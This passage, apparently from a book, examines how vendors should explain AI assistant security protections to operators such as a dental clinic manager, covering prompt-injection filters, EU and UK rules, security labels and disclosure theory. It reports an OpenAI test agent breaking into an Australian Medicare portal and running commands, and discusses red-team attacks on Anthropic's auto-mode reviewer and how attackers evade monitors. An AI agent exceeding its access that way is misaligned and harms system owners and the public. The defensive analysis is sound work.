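The earlier calculation about false alarms shows the difference. In percentages, one email in 10,000 is malicious, the software detects 90% of malicious emails, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Few people can work out from this how many alarms are genuine. In natural frequencies, the same facts read:

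> Of 100,000 emails, 10 are malicious. The software flags 9 of these. It also flags about 1,000 harmless emails.

Now the answer is close at hand: about 9 of 1,009 alarms are genuine.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students problems of this kind, many about medical tests. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined results from 35 articles and found about 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies helped a lot, but about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong with them, so a vendor should do the calculation itself and print the result.

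Using counts also forces a writer to say what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Many Europeans thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. A manager who reads that a filter "fails 2% of the time" could similarly think it fails on 2% of all emails, or for about ten minutes of an eight-hour day.

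These studies dealt with diseases and weather. Attackers, unlike either, change tactics in response to published numbers, so a description of a security filter also needs a date and a sentence about people who keep trying to get past it.

### A wording for the clinic

Suppose the vendor has tested its email filter on 1,000 different malicious emails and the filter missed 20. The address list needs only the short description it already has, but the settings page could describe the filter like this:

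> The filter misses some malicious emails. In a September test, we sent it 1,000, and it missed 20. If 100 clinics each received five such emails in a year, about 10 clinics would have at least one get past the filter. Someone who keeps rewriting their emails would get more through. Check the recipient and open the attachments before you approve a message.

This description is longer than the description of the list because the manager needs more facts to use it. It gives the result for clinics as well as for emails because she is responsible for one clinic and can't tell how bad 20 in 1,000 is. An email that gets past the filter still has to mislead the assistant and get around the address list before any records leave, so the 10 clinics would not all lose data. The vendor could add that sentence for the manager, but on the receptionist's card it could sound like permission to stop checking.

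If the test had produced no failures, the vendor should resist writing "0%" or "blocks all known attacks". With the design that Trajectory Labs used, an honest version would be:

> In July, testers tried each of 72 attacks 10 times, and none succeeded. A test of this size can miss a weakness that lets through up to 4 in 100 similar attacks.

The second sentence will surprise most readers, and a marketing department would probably want to cut it. Without it, the manager might give the assistant access to every patient's file based on the results of 72 attacks.

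## What operators are told, and who checks it for them

The clinic's manager can learn what "none of 72 attacks succeeded" means, but she can't repeat the test, judge the testers' skill, or tell whether the vendor left out a worse result. Without knowing anything about language models, she can still ask who did the testing, who paid for it, and what would happen to the vendor if the claim turned out to be false.

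She already relies on answers like these for the clinic's steriliser. She couldn't inspect a pressure vessel herself, so an engineer inspects it and signs a certificate, and she checks the name and date. This is delegated understanding, in which someone who can't judge a protection judges whether a competent and independent party has checked it.

### What delegated understanding needs

Four things have to be in place:

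1. **A stated claim.** It has to be specific enough to be false. "The assistant cannot email anyone who is not on the list" qualifies, but "enterprise-grade protection" does not.
2. **A capable checker.** Somebody with the right skills and enough access has to test the claim.
3. **Independence.** The checker must be able to report a bad result without suffering for it.
4. **A consequence.** A false claim has to cost the vendor more than it brings in.

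In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a novice can compare experts by their track records, interests, credentials and the agreement of other experts, even when the novice can't follow their arguments. He also warned that agreement adds little if the other experts are only repeating the first one. So if three magazine articles quote the same vendor's test, the manager has evidence from only one test.

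Testers are usually only partly independent, because vendors normally pay for tests of their own products. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, for example, but Trajectory Labs used scenarios it had kept from Anthropic. The manager should ask who chose the attacks and whether the testers were free to publish whatever they found.

Delegation also has a limit, because an auditor can confirm that the email software enforces the address list but not that the list contains the right dentists.

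### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to tell their customers a good deal about security, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information" for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. The supplier must state the level of cybersecurity it tested and the deployer can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that might change it. The instructions must also cover human oversight, maintenance and, where relevant, how to read the system's logs.

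Article 15 sets the standard covered in those instructions. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their life, according to *Art. 15 AI Act*, a copy of the law from the consultancy DATUREX. The word "appropriate" sets no limit on how many malicious emails may get through, so a deployer would depend on the figure in the instructions.

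Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Lawmakers said that delays in technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Most systems on the market by those dates will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

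The clinic's assistant would probably never be covered, because answering email and booking appointments are not on the list of high-risk uses. But if the clinic is in the EU, the Act places one duty on it. Until July 2026, organisations that use AI had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support it, because lawmakers considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and particularly burdensome for smaller ones. The manager could probably point to the card beside the receptionist's keyboard as one such measure, and she would not have to show that he had understood it.

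### The Cyber Resilience Act and the UK code

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to matter to the clinic because it covers ordinary software and connected devices, whatever their risk. It would probably cover an assistant that the clinic installs on its computers, but might not cover one that runs purely as a website. The Act's reporting duties start in September 2026, and most of its other provisions, including the duty to inform users, apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to supply instructions that are "clear, understandable, intelligible and legible". "Legible" here presumably means only readable, but the required contents come close to the three questions that make a protection legible in the fuller sense.

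The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but it is the only one of the three texts written specifically about AI security. It names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. If developers can't resolve a threat, the code requires them to tell "System Operators", who must then tell "End-users". Because developers can't resolve prompt injection, a vendor that follows the code has to explain it to the manager, who has to explain it to the receptionist.

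| What people need to know | AI Act, Article 13 | Cyber Resilience Act | UK code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the protection stops | The tested level of cybersecurity | The product's security properties | The guardrails |
| What it does not stop | Circumstances that may affect that level | Foreseeable uses or misuses that may create significant risks | Unresolved threats and possible failure modes |
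| What is left to do | Human oversight and maintenance | Measures for secure use, from setup onward | Recommended actions |
| Who must be told | The organisation using the system | The product's users | Operators, who then tell end-users |
| Which suppliers it binds | Those of high-risk systems | Those of most software and devices sold in the EU | None, as it is voluntary |

None of the texts requires anyone to test the instructions on readers, so a supplier could satisfy every row of this table and still leave the receptionist confused. The code does ask for guidance that ordinary people can use. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary of the code, lists accessible guidance on a system's limitations and failure modes, and support during and after a security incident.

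Under the code, a small operator also has a lot to do. The manager would have to test the assistant with the developer's help before her staff used it, and re-run evaluations of the model. A dental practice could send itself a harmless email with hidden instructions, but could do little more than that. The code's other provision, which makes delegated understanding a duty, is more realistic. An operator that works with an outside provider must carry out "a due diligence assessment" and should make sure that the provider follows the code.

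### Who verifies what suppliers say

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer of an ordinary product can assess the product itself and declare "on its sole responsibility" that it meets the requirements. Stricter rules apply to products listed as important, such as web browsers and password managers. For some of these, an outside organisation called a notified body must examine the design and the evidence. Products carry the same CE mark whichever way they were assessed, so to tell the difference the manager would have to look up the declaration of conformity, which must name any notified body involved.

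Even then, she might not be able to read what the examiners found, because a notified body may release its report only if the manufacturer agrees, except where its duties to the authorities require it. Without that agreement, she would know that competent examiners were satisfied, but not what had worried them.

The UK code recommends independent security testers without requiring them, and says that developers should share test findings with operators. The government planned the code as the basis for an international standard, which ETSI (2026), the European telecommunications standards body, announced in January. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the same 13 principles. Its opening pages direct it "solely to professionals" with enough experience to interpret it, so ETSI does not expect the manager to read it. A companion document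 explains how to assess whether a system conforms. If a vendor advertises that its assistant meets the standard, she should ask whether the vendor or an accredited laboratory did the assessment, because a vendor's assessment of its own product is not independent.

For customers, the weakest part of these arrangements is the consequences for giving bad information. The AI Act allows fines for companies that give misleading information to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems. These fines help the regulator get honest answers, but they don't help a clinic that relied on a bad description.

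### System cards

AI developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested its abilities and risks. System cards often contain the most detailed public evidence about prompt injection, but developers write them mainly for researchers and policymakers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, is more than 100 pages long. In one set of tests, Opus 4 resisted 71% of prompt injections without additional safeguards and 89% with them.

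A practice manager who found those two numbers would not know which one applied to her assistant. She bought it from a vendor that may have built it on such a model, and only the vendor knows whether the safeguards are on. A card describes a model as it was at release, and the vendor might replace the model next month without telling her.

She could reasonably conclude from a system card that the developer looked for the problem and found that it was not solved. She could not learn that much from a sales page, and a developer that publishes an unflattering number gives outsiders something to challenge. But the developer ran most of the tests and chose what to include, so the card is closer to a claim than to an independent check. A single page from her own vendor that named the model, the safeguards in use and the date of the last test would serve her better.

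### Security labels for connected devices

Governments have developed labels for products such as cameras and baby monitors, whose buyers can't inspect the software either. Unlike the risk labels inside an AI product, these certify that somebody has met a standard. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020, has four levels:

| Level | What it means | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
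| 1 | The device meets basic requirements, such as no shared default password | The manufacturer declares it |
| 2 | The manufacturer also designed and developed it securely | The manufacturer declares it |
| 3 | The software has no known common weaknesses | An approved laboratory analyses it |
| 4 | The device resists common attacks | An approved laboratory tries to break in |

If the clinic bought a camera for its waiting room, the manager could conclude from a level 4 label that a qualified outside tester had tried and failed to break into it, but from a level 1 label only that the manufacturer had made a promise to the government. This difference matters more than the number of stars suggests, and she would have to look up what each level means.

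The US Cyber Trust Mark, for which the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules in March 2024, is a single logo with no levels. Products qualify for it after testing by a recognised laboratory. A QR code beside the logo is meant to lead to details such as how long the manufacturer will provide security updates. A single logo is simpler for shoppers, but they could misread it the way they misread the browser padlock.

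In *Ask the Experts* (2020), Emami-Naeini and colleagues consulted 22 privacy and security specialists over three rounds about what such a label should contain. They divided the information into a short layer for the package and a longer one online, which lets a journalist or a consultant check details on a buyer's behalf. In a later study of 1,371 people, they found that most label entries meant to signal higher or lower risk did so. But people's willingness to buy did not always match the risk they perceived, sometimes because they expected the safer option to be less convenient. The participants judged imaginary purchases, so the study is better evidence of what people understand than of what they would buy.

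Neither scheme certifies how well an AI assistant resists malicious emails, and extending them to do so would not be easy. A laboratory can check a camera for a shared default password and get the same answer every time. It could check the clinic's address list the same way, but a label for the email filter would have to give a failure rate and expire whenever the vendor changed the model.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

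Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024, is a system of servers for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple claims that the servers use a person's data only to answer the request, do not keep it afterward, and do not let even Apple's own staff see it. Most companies that make such promises ask customers to take their word for it. Apple designed the system so that outsiders could catch it in a lie:

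1. Apple publishes the software that runs on the servers and records each version in a public log, which it can add to but cannot secretly alter.
2. Before sending a request, the user's device asks the server for cryptographic proof of which software it is running.
3. If that version is not in the log, the device refuses to send the data.

Researchers can examine the published versions of the software on their own computers, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. The manager would not have to examine anything, because her device checks the server each time and she can rely on researchers to study the software. Their wish to embarrass Apple or collect a reward is a better guarantee than Apple's reputation alone.

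She could conclude that Apple would find it very hard to read her requests in secret. Publishing the software makes inspection possible, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked hard enough to find every flaw. The design also depends on Apple's hardware to report accurately which software is running.

Private Cloud Compute would not have helped with the insurer's email, because it protects a request only from the company that processes it. The servers could run exactly the published software while the model followed the attacker's instructions. A vendor could still use the method for rule-based protections, for instance by publishing the code that enforces the address list. The method would be much less useful for the filter, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which emails it will miss.

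### App privacy labels that were wrong

Apple began requiring privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020. They look like food labels and list the kinds of data an app collects, but the developers fill them in. In January 2021 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler checked the traffic from about two dozen apps and found more than a dozen whose labels were false or misleading. One game was labeled as collecting no data but sent information about his phone to advertising companies. Each label linked to a notice that Apple had not verified the information.

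Google introduced similar labels for Android apps in 2022. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the labels of 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and reported in 2023 that nearly 80% had discrepancies. Mozilla did not measure what data the apps sent, so its study can't show whether the label or the policy was wrong in each case. A customer who read only the label could not tell that the two disagreed.

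These labels met the first condition for delegated understanding and failed the others. They stated a claim in a clear format and appeared to have a powerful company's backing. A well-designed label that nobody verifies can make matters worse, because people reasonably assume that somebody has checked a standard form in an official shop. If AI vendors start writing security labels for their own assistants, the manager should treat them as advertising until she knows who checks them.

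### Zoom's encryption claims

Zoom, the video-meeting company, told customers that it protected meetings with end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from accessing them. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in November 2020 that this had been untrue since at least 2016. Zoom held keys that could have let it access meetings, and it used weaker encryption than it advertised. Some of the claims appeared in guides for healthcare customers on complying with HIPAA. A clinic manager who chose Zoom because of those guides would have acted responsibly, but should also have asked who had checked Zoom's claims.

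Outsiders exposed the problem in spring 2020, when the pandemic had made Zoom indispensable. *The Intercept* reported that meetings were not encrypted end to end, and researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that the encryption was weaker than Zoom had claimed. They could check Zoom's claims because they were precise. An expert can often tell whether a service uses end-to-end encryption by examining its software and traffic. They could not have disproved a slogan such as "your meetings are safe with us", and the regulator would have had less to act on.

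The consequences for Zoom were late and mild. It settled without admitting the allegations and paid no fine. It agreed to set up a security programme, have an independent assessor review it every two years, and not misrepresent its security again. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it did nothing for the small businesses that had relied on Zoom's claims. In 2021 Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle a private lawsuit over its privacy and security practices, again without admitting wrongdoing. That was a small sum for a company whose yearly revenue had passed $2.6 billion.

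The case partly supports delegated understanding, because the system caught a false claim that customers could not have caught themselves, but only after about four years and the onset of a pandemic. An AI vendor would be harder to catch, because "our AI detects malicious emails" is true even of a filter that detects one in ten. The manager should therefore ask for claims that an expert could prove wrong, and be suspicious of a vendor that avoids making any.

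### The Australian Medicare portal

A customer also depends on others to learn when a protection has failed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending in Australia as part of an internal test. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament:

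| Period | Length | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew, but the portal's owner did not |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | The owner received the notice, confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline |

According to OpenAI's notice, the agent made the server carry out instructions through its public interface, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal doesn't hold individual records, though the agent did see non-public statistics.

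OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42 am to a mailbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the channel.

### Prompt notice or a fix first

The strongest reason for prompt notice is that the people affected can act. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that others might have found. Services Australia took the portal offline the same evening it confirmed the flaw. It could also check OpenAI's account because it had the server's logs, and on 18 September it was still reviewing them to make sure that the agent had done no more than the notice described. A company reporting its own failure has an interest in minimizing it, and the longer it waits, the more likely old logs are to have been deleted.

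There are also serious reasons to wait. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It had found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, which may have turned up many suspicious cases that proved harmless. If it had reported every case immediately, agencies would have wasted time on false alarms and perhaps learned to ignore its messages. Even with OpenAI's description, Services Australia took until the fifth day to confirm the flaw, although that period included a weekend.

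The other reason is that a warning can help attackers who read it before anyone has repaired the flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore lets manufacturers, in justified cases, delay publishing details of a flaw they have fixed until users have had a chance to install the update. It also lets the authorities delay passing on a sensitive notice.

But this is an argument against telling the public, and OpenAI could have told Services Australia in confidence. It could not have fixed the flaw first, because the flaw was in someone else's server. Establishing the facts would justify a delay of some days, but it is a poor excuse for four weeks when OpenAI could have sent a short message describing the findings as provisional.

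The Act allows for uncertainty by dividing the notice into stages. A manufacturer that learns of a severe incident affecting its product's security must send the authorities an early warning, which can be very short, within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a further month. Staged reporting like this lets a company be both quick and accurate, although these rules would not have covered an internal test that damaged an Australian server.

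Users have less certainty than the authorities about when they will be told of an incident. The manufacturer must inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them what they can do about it, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. If the manufacturer doesn't do so in time, the authorities may inform users themselves. An organisation that has been attacked can also have reasons for keeping quiet. According to Information Age, the security chief of Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

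The clinic could easily repeat the mistake with the mailbox. Its vendor would probably send a security notice to the address on the account, which is the inbox the assistant reads. The assistant might file the notice under "routine", or delete it if an attacker had taken control of the assistant. The manager should give the vendor her phone number and a second email address the assistant can't open. Before she signs the contract, she should also ask how soon the vendor would call her.

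## Whether explaining a protection weakens it

A criminal can open an account with the clinic's vendor and read the same settings page as the manager. If the page admits that the email filter misses some attacks and can't detect false claims, he gets a hint about what to try. The vendor might therefore want to tell its customers as little as possible. The argument for doing so has three premises:

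1. Explanations written for users also reach attackers.
2. What attackers learn from them makes attacks cheaper or more likely to succeed.
3. The added harm is greater than the benefit to users.

The vendor is right only if all three are true, and that depends mostly on what the explanation contains.

### What attackers already know

The first premise is true of anything a vendor shows to all its customers. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it "simply not realistic" to keep a widely distributed system secret. Swire (2001) argued in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that even if Microsoft told only authorised repair staff about a flaw in its email program Outlook, thousands or even millions of people might have to know, and the secret would probably leak. Similarly, if receptionists at 1,000 clinics need to know that they must still open attachments, attackers can find out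 too. The card beside the receptionist's keyboard is different, because normally only the clinic's staff can read it.

The second premise is harder to judge. An explanation helps attackers only if it contains something they don't already know, and outsiders can't easily tell what attackers know. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) points out that information also circulates among attackers in an underground market, and that it is hard to know how well this market works.

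The basic facts about prompt injection are public, and attackers can learn more by trying attacks, as the automated attacker did in the test of nine defence setups.

More detailed information can help attackers, however. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure, and found that full disclosure made the attacks spread faster. Details of a specific flaw can show an attacker where to start, while a general statement such as "the filter misses some emails" helps him very little.

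### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic reply to the objection comes from military codes. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The telegraph had given armies many more messages to protect, and soldiers in the field needed ciphers that worked without large codebooks, which an enemy could capture. His second requirement was that the system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands.

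Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version of the principle, which is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else should be considered public knowledge. An army that loses a key can quickly choose a new one, but it can't easily redesign its cipher and retrain everyone who uses it. Under the principle, designers should assume that the enemy already has the design, but they don't have to publish it.

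Kerckhoffs's sixth requirement was that the system be easy to use, without a long list of rules to remember. He wanted a cipher that soldiers could operate easily and that would stay secure even if an enemy studied it.

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the same idea to computers in their principle of open design. A protection should depend on keys or passwords rather than on attackers' ignorance of its design, because keys and passwords are easier to guard. Many reviewers can then examine the protection without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check whether it is good enough. The clinic's manager couldn't check it herself, but she benefits if others can. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard their principles as absolute rules, and they accepted that people's lack of knowledge about computers might protect information well enough in some cases.

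The clinic's address list fits this principle well. The vendor could publish the code that enforces it, because knowing how the list works doesn't let anyone send email to an address that isn't on it. The clinic does have to guard the password to the manager's account, since anyone who has it can change the list, and the listed dentists have to guard the passwords to their mailboxes. If someone steals one of these passwords, its owner can replace it. Similarly, the details of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode can be public, because knowing which features it turns off doesn't let an attacker turn them back on.

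### A filter has no key

The security of a good key or password comes from the number of possibilities, and a wrong guess rules out only one of them. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. That may be enough if an attacker has to type each guess by hand, but a computer that makes a million guesses per second can try them all in less than half a second. Each extra letter multiplies the attacker's work by 26, so the defender can calculate how much a longer password would help.

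Nobody can do the same calculation for the clinic's email filter. Its decisions depend on many numbers set during training, and it gets some emails wrong. An attacker doesn't need to know these numbers to find a mistake, because he can try different emails and see which ones get past it. Unlike a wrong password, a failed email may give him an idea of what to change.

The vendor could keep the numbers secret, but they would make a poor key because replacing them would mean training the filter again, and a new filter trained on similar emails would probably repeat many of the old mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised a related limit, which is that attackers often get past a protection by finding an error in it, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take.

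Swire suggested that software companies could ship many slightly different versions of a program, so that an attack on one copy would not necessarily work on another. This variation could partly replace a key. A vendor could likewise vary its filter between clinics, or change it at unpredictable times. But each version may have its own bugs, and the filter would be harder to test, since a failure rate measured on one version might not apply to the others.

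Kerckhoffs's principle therefore doesn't prove that a vendor can safely publish everything about a filter. But if the filter works only as long as attackers don't understand it, the principle gives the manager reason to expect it to fail one day and to keep the address list as a second protection.

### Swire's model

Swire wanted to reconcile two slogans. Many computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the article he published on this in 2004. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

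| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Secrecy makes most sense in the military case and least sense in the open-source case. According to Swire's 2001 draft, how well secrecy works depends on three conditions:

- how often attackers can try
- how much they learn from each attempt
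- whether they share what they learn

Swire gives the example of a pit covered by leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser, but everyone who hears about it will then walk around it. The owner can fix this by filling in the pit and digging another somewhere else. A hidden camera, by contrast, can film a hundred trespassers without any of them noticing. Swire concludes that surveillance can stay secret even in computer security, where most other tricks soon stop working.

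The model drew criticism from people who find software flaws for a living. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, objected that Swire had misunderstood what an attack is. A researcher usually has a copy of the program on his own computer and can start again after every failure without the defender ever noticing. Aitel mentioned attacks on web applications as one of the few exceptions.

Many AI assistants fall under this exception because the model runs on the vendor's servers. An attacker who wants to practise on the real product has to do it where the vendor can watch. OpenAI reports that its monitors can sometimes catch people developing prompt injections on its platform before they use them on anyone. Attackers could instead practise on a model they can download, but a prompt injection that works there may fail against the vendor's product.

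Aitel also complained that nobody could test Swire's claims. Shostack + Friends Blog made the narrower objection that a defender who underestimates how much attackers learn from each attempt will make bad decisions. Swire replied that the amount attackers learn is often hard to estimate. His model is better for comparing situations than for calculating how much secrecy is worth in any one of them.

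The difference between a popular chatbot and the clinic is large enough for such a comparison. The number of attempts on the clinic is the earlier estimate:

| | Chatbot with millions of users | One clinic's private settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Very many, often at little cost | About five a year |
| What attackers learn from each | A lot, because they can use their own accounts and read the answers | Little, unless the assistant replies to them |
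| Whether they share it | Often, because the same attack may work on other customers | Rarely, because it is no use against other clinics |
| Whether disclosure improves the defence | Yes, because outside researchers can find flaws | Hardly, because outsiders don't know which dentists belong on the list |

The chatbot's general design won't stay secret, and being open about it brings in people who can help. Secrecy works better for the clinic, whose manager has no reason to put her list of addresses on its website. An attacker could use the list to learn whose mailbox is worth taking over. She can still tell patients that the assistant emails records only to dentists she has approved. But she shouldn't rely on the list staying secret, since anyone could guess that it includes the nearest orthodontist.

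### Five levels of detail

The debate often treats disclosure as a single decision, but a vendor can explain a protection at several levels of detail. These are the levels for the clinic's filter:

| What the vendor discloses | Example | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the protection exists | "A filter checks your incoming email" | Users, slightly; attackers learn almost nothing |
| What it guarantees | "It checks every email before the assistant reads it" | Users and the patients who ask them questions |
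| Where it stops | "It misses some attacks and does not detect false claims" | Mainly users, who learn what to check; attackers get a hint |
| Its thresholds and training data | How suspicious an email must look before the filter holds it, and the emails it learned from | Researchers and testers, but also skilled attackers |
| Its live detection signals | The patterns that the vendor's monitors are looking for this week | Almost only attackers |

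Users need the third level most, because it covers what they still have to do themselves. It also helps attackers, but they can find it out on their own much more easily than users can. An attacker can send a hundred test emails to his own account. The receptionist sees about five attacks a year, may recognise none of them, and would never discover from experience that the filter can't detect false claims.

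A vendor can give attackers less of a hint by leaving out limits that don't affect what users do. The receptionist needs to know that the filter can't detect false claims, because he can phone the sender to check them, but he doesn't need to know that it does slightly worse in one language than another if he opens every attachment anyway.

Security professionals often delay announcing a flaw until they can repair it. Swire saw some sense in this, because experts he interviewed told him that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly and that some attackers follow instructions they don't understand. But nobody knows how to repair the general weakness to prompt injection, so a vendor that waited for a repair before disclosing it might never disclose it.

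OpenAI mostly stays within the first three levels. It lists its training, monitors and sandboxes and admits that attacks remain possible, but it doesn't publish the monitors' thresholds or signals. It says it can quickly update the monitors to block new attacks. In Swire's terms, the monitors are pits that OpenAI keeps moving, and publishing their positions would only help attackers.

Anthropic reveals more about its automated reviewer, auto mode, including the information it receives, the kind of mistake it tends to make and all its default rules. Anthropic has not reported whether publishing these details has helped attackers, so the example shows only that a major vendor considers the risk acceptable.

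Confidential sharing often suits the fourth level. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode, it gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. Anthropic reports that after it strengthened the reviewer, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks in the withheld set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Users benefited from this improvement without Anthropic having to publish the attacks.

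A vendor may also call something a security secret for reasons other than security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later paper in which Swire separates the wish to keep attackers out from the wish to beat competitors. In his 2001 draft, he argued that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society. A vendor may also want to hide a filter's poor test results because they are embarrassing, whether or not they would help an attacker. The manager can ask whether the vendor has shown the results in confidence to an independent tester. If the vendor refuses to do even that, fear of attackers is probably not its main reason for secrecy.

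### What secrecy is worth

Suppose secrecy about a filter cuts an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 1% per try. If the tries are independent, the attacker then needs 100 tries on average to succeed, up from 50.

The value of keeping a protection secret depends on what the 50 extra attempts cost the attacker. If software can generate and send each one for a tenth of a cent, all 50 cost five cents, and secrecy delays the attacker only briefly.

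The result changes if the vendor sometimes notices failed attempts. Suppose it notices each failure with probability q and then shuts the attacker out for good. His chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

| Chance that the vendor notices a failed try | Attacker succeeds without secrecy (p = 2%) | Attacker succeeds with secrecy (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
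| 1% | 67% | 50% |
| 5% | 29% | 17% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 2.0% |

If nobody notices the attempts, keeping the filter secret doesn't change whether the attacker eventually succeeds. Secrecy comes close to halving the attacker's chance only when the vendor notices failures much more often than the attacker succeeds. In this example, better monitoring lowers the attacker's chance more than secrecy does. If the vendor notices half of the failures instead of 1%, the chance falls from 67% to 3.9% without any secrecy about the filter. This is a good reason to keep the live detection signals secret, since attackers who know them can avoid being noticed.

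An attacker may be able to open a new account after the vendor closes the first, so the figures for high detection rates are optimistic unless opening an account takes money or effort.

Secrecy is also useful if the number of tries is small for some other reason. Suppose the clinic receives five malicious emails a year from people who have not practised on the filter. Lowering the success rate from 2% to 1% per email cuts the chance that at least one succeeds from 9.6% to 4.9%, which is a worthwhile reduction. But if attackers practise elsewhere first, they will send emails that have already worked, and the lower figure will no longer apply.

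### Whether the harm exceeds the benefit

The third premise compares this harm with what users gain. Suppose 1% of malicious emails succeed when the vendor explains nothing, and the receptionist stops none of these. An explanation raises the attackers' success rate to p₁ before anyone in the clinic checks, but it also leads him to stop some of the successful attacks. The clinic is better off if the share he stops is greater than

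1 − 1% / p₁

If the explanation doubles the attackers' success rate to 2%, he has to stop more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That is a lot to expect of a busy person, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers blocked. If the explanation raises the rate to 1.1%, he has to stop about 9%, which seems more realistic, and if it raises the rate to 1.01%, stopping 1% is enough.

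A vendor could justify telling a non-specialist that a filter misses false claims, but probably not publishing the filter's thresholds, which would help attackers considerably and give the non-specialist nothing to act on. Nobody seems to have measured either the help to attackers or the benefit to non-specialists for an AI product, so it remains uncertain whether explanations with an intermediate level of detail are justified.

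The calculation also leaves out the manager's decisions. If she learns that the filter misses some attacks, she may decide not to connect the patients' records. A successful email attack would then do much less damage, even if the explanation had made it slightly more likely. This protection also works when the receptionist isn't paying attention.

### Telling users why something was blocked

A block notice is harder to keep general because it concerns a particular action. If the assistant refuses to send an email, the receptionist wants to know why. But an attacker with his own account can see the same kind of notice, change his email and try again. The vendor could write the notice in several ways:

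| What the notice contains | What the receptionist can do | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Message not sent" | Only guess at the cause | That something blocked it |
| "This address is not on the clinic's list" | Phone the recipient or ask the manager | A rule that the vendor can safely publish |
| "This email may contain instructions aimed at your assistant" | Read the email himself and phone the sender | Which protection reacted |
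| The exact sentence that alarmed the filter, with a score | Judge the email faster | What to change next time |

For a rule-based protection, the vendor can give the full reason, because an attacker who knows the rule still can't get around it by rewording his email. For a statistical one, the third version is usually the best compromise, because it gives the receptionist something to do without showing the attacker how close he came. Even the first version reveals that the attempt failed, so hiding the reason only slows attackers' learning, and it leaves honest users to guess.

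The notice doesn't have to reach everyone involved. The person who sent the insurer's email can't see the receptionist's screen, and the assistant should not send him an explanation of why it ignored his instructions. But the lack of a reply can cause problems when the sender is honest. If the filter held a specialist's genuine request for X-rays, the patient would wait until the receptionist noticed and phoned the specialist's practice.

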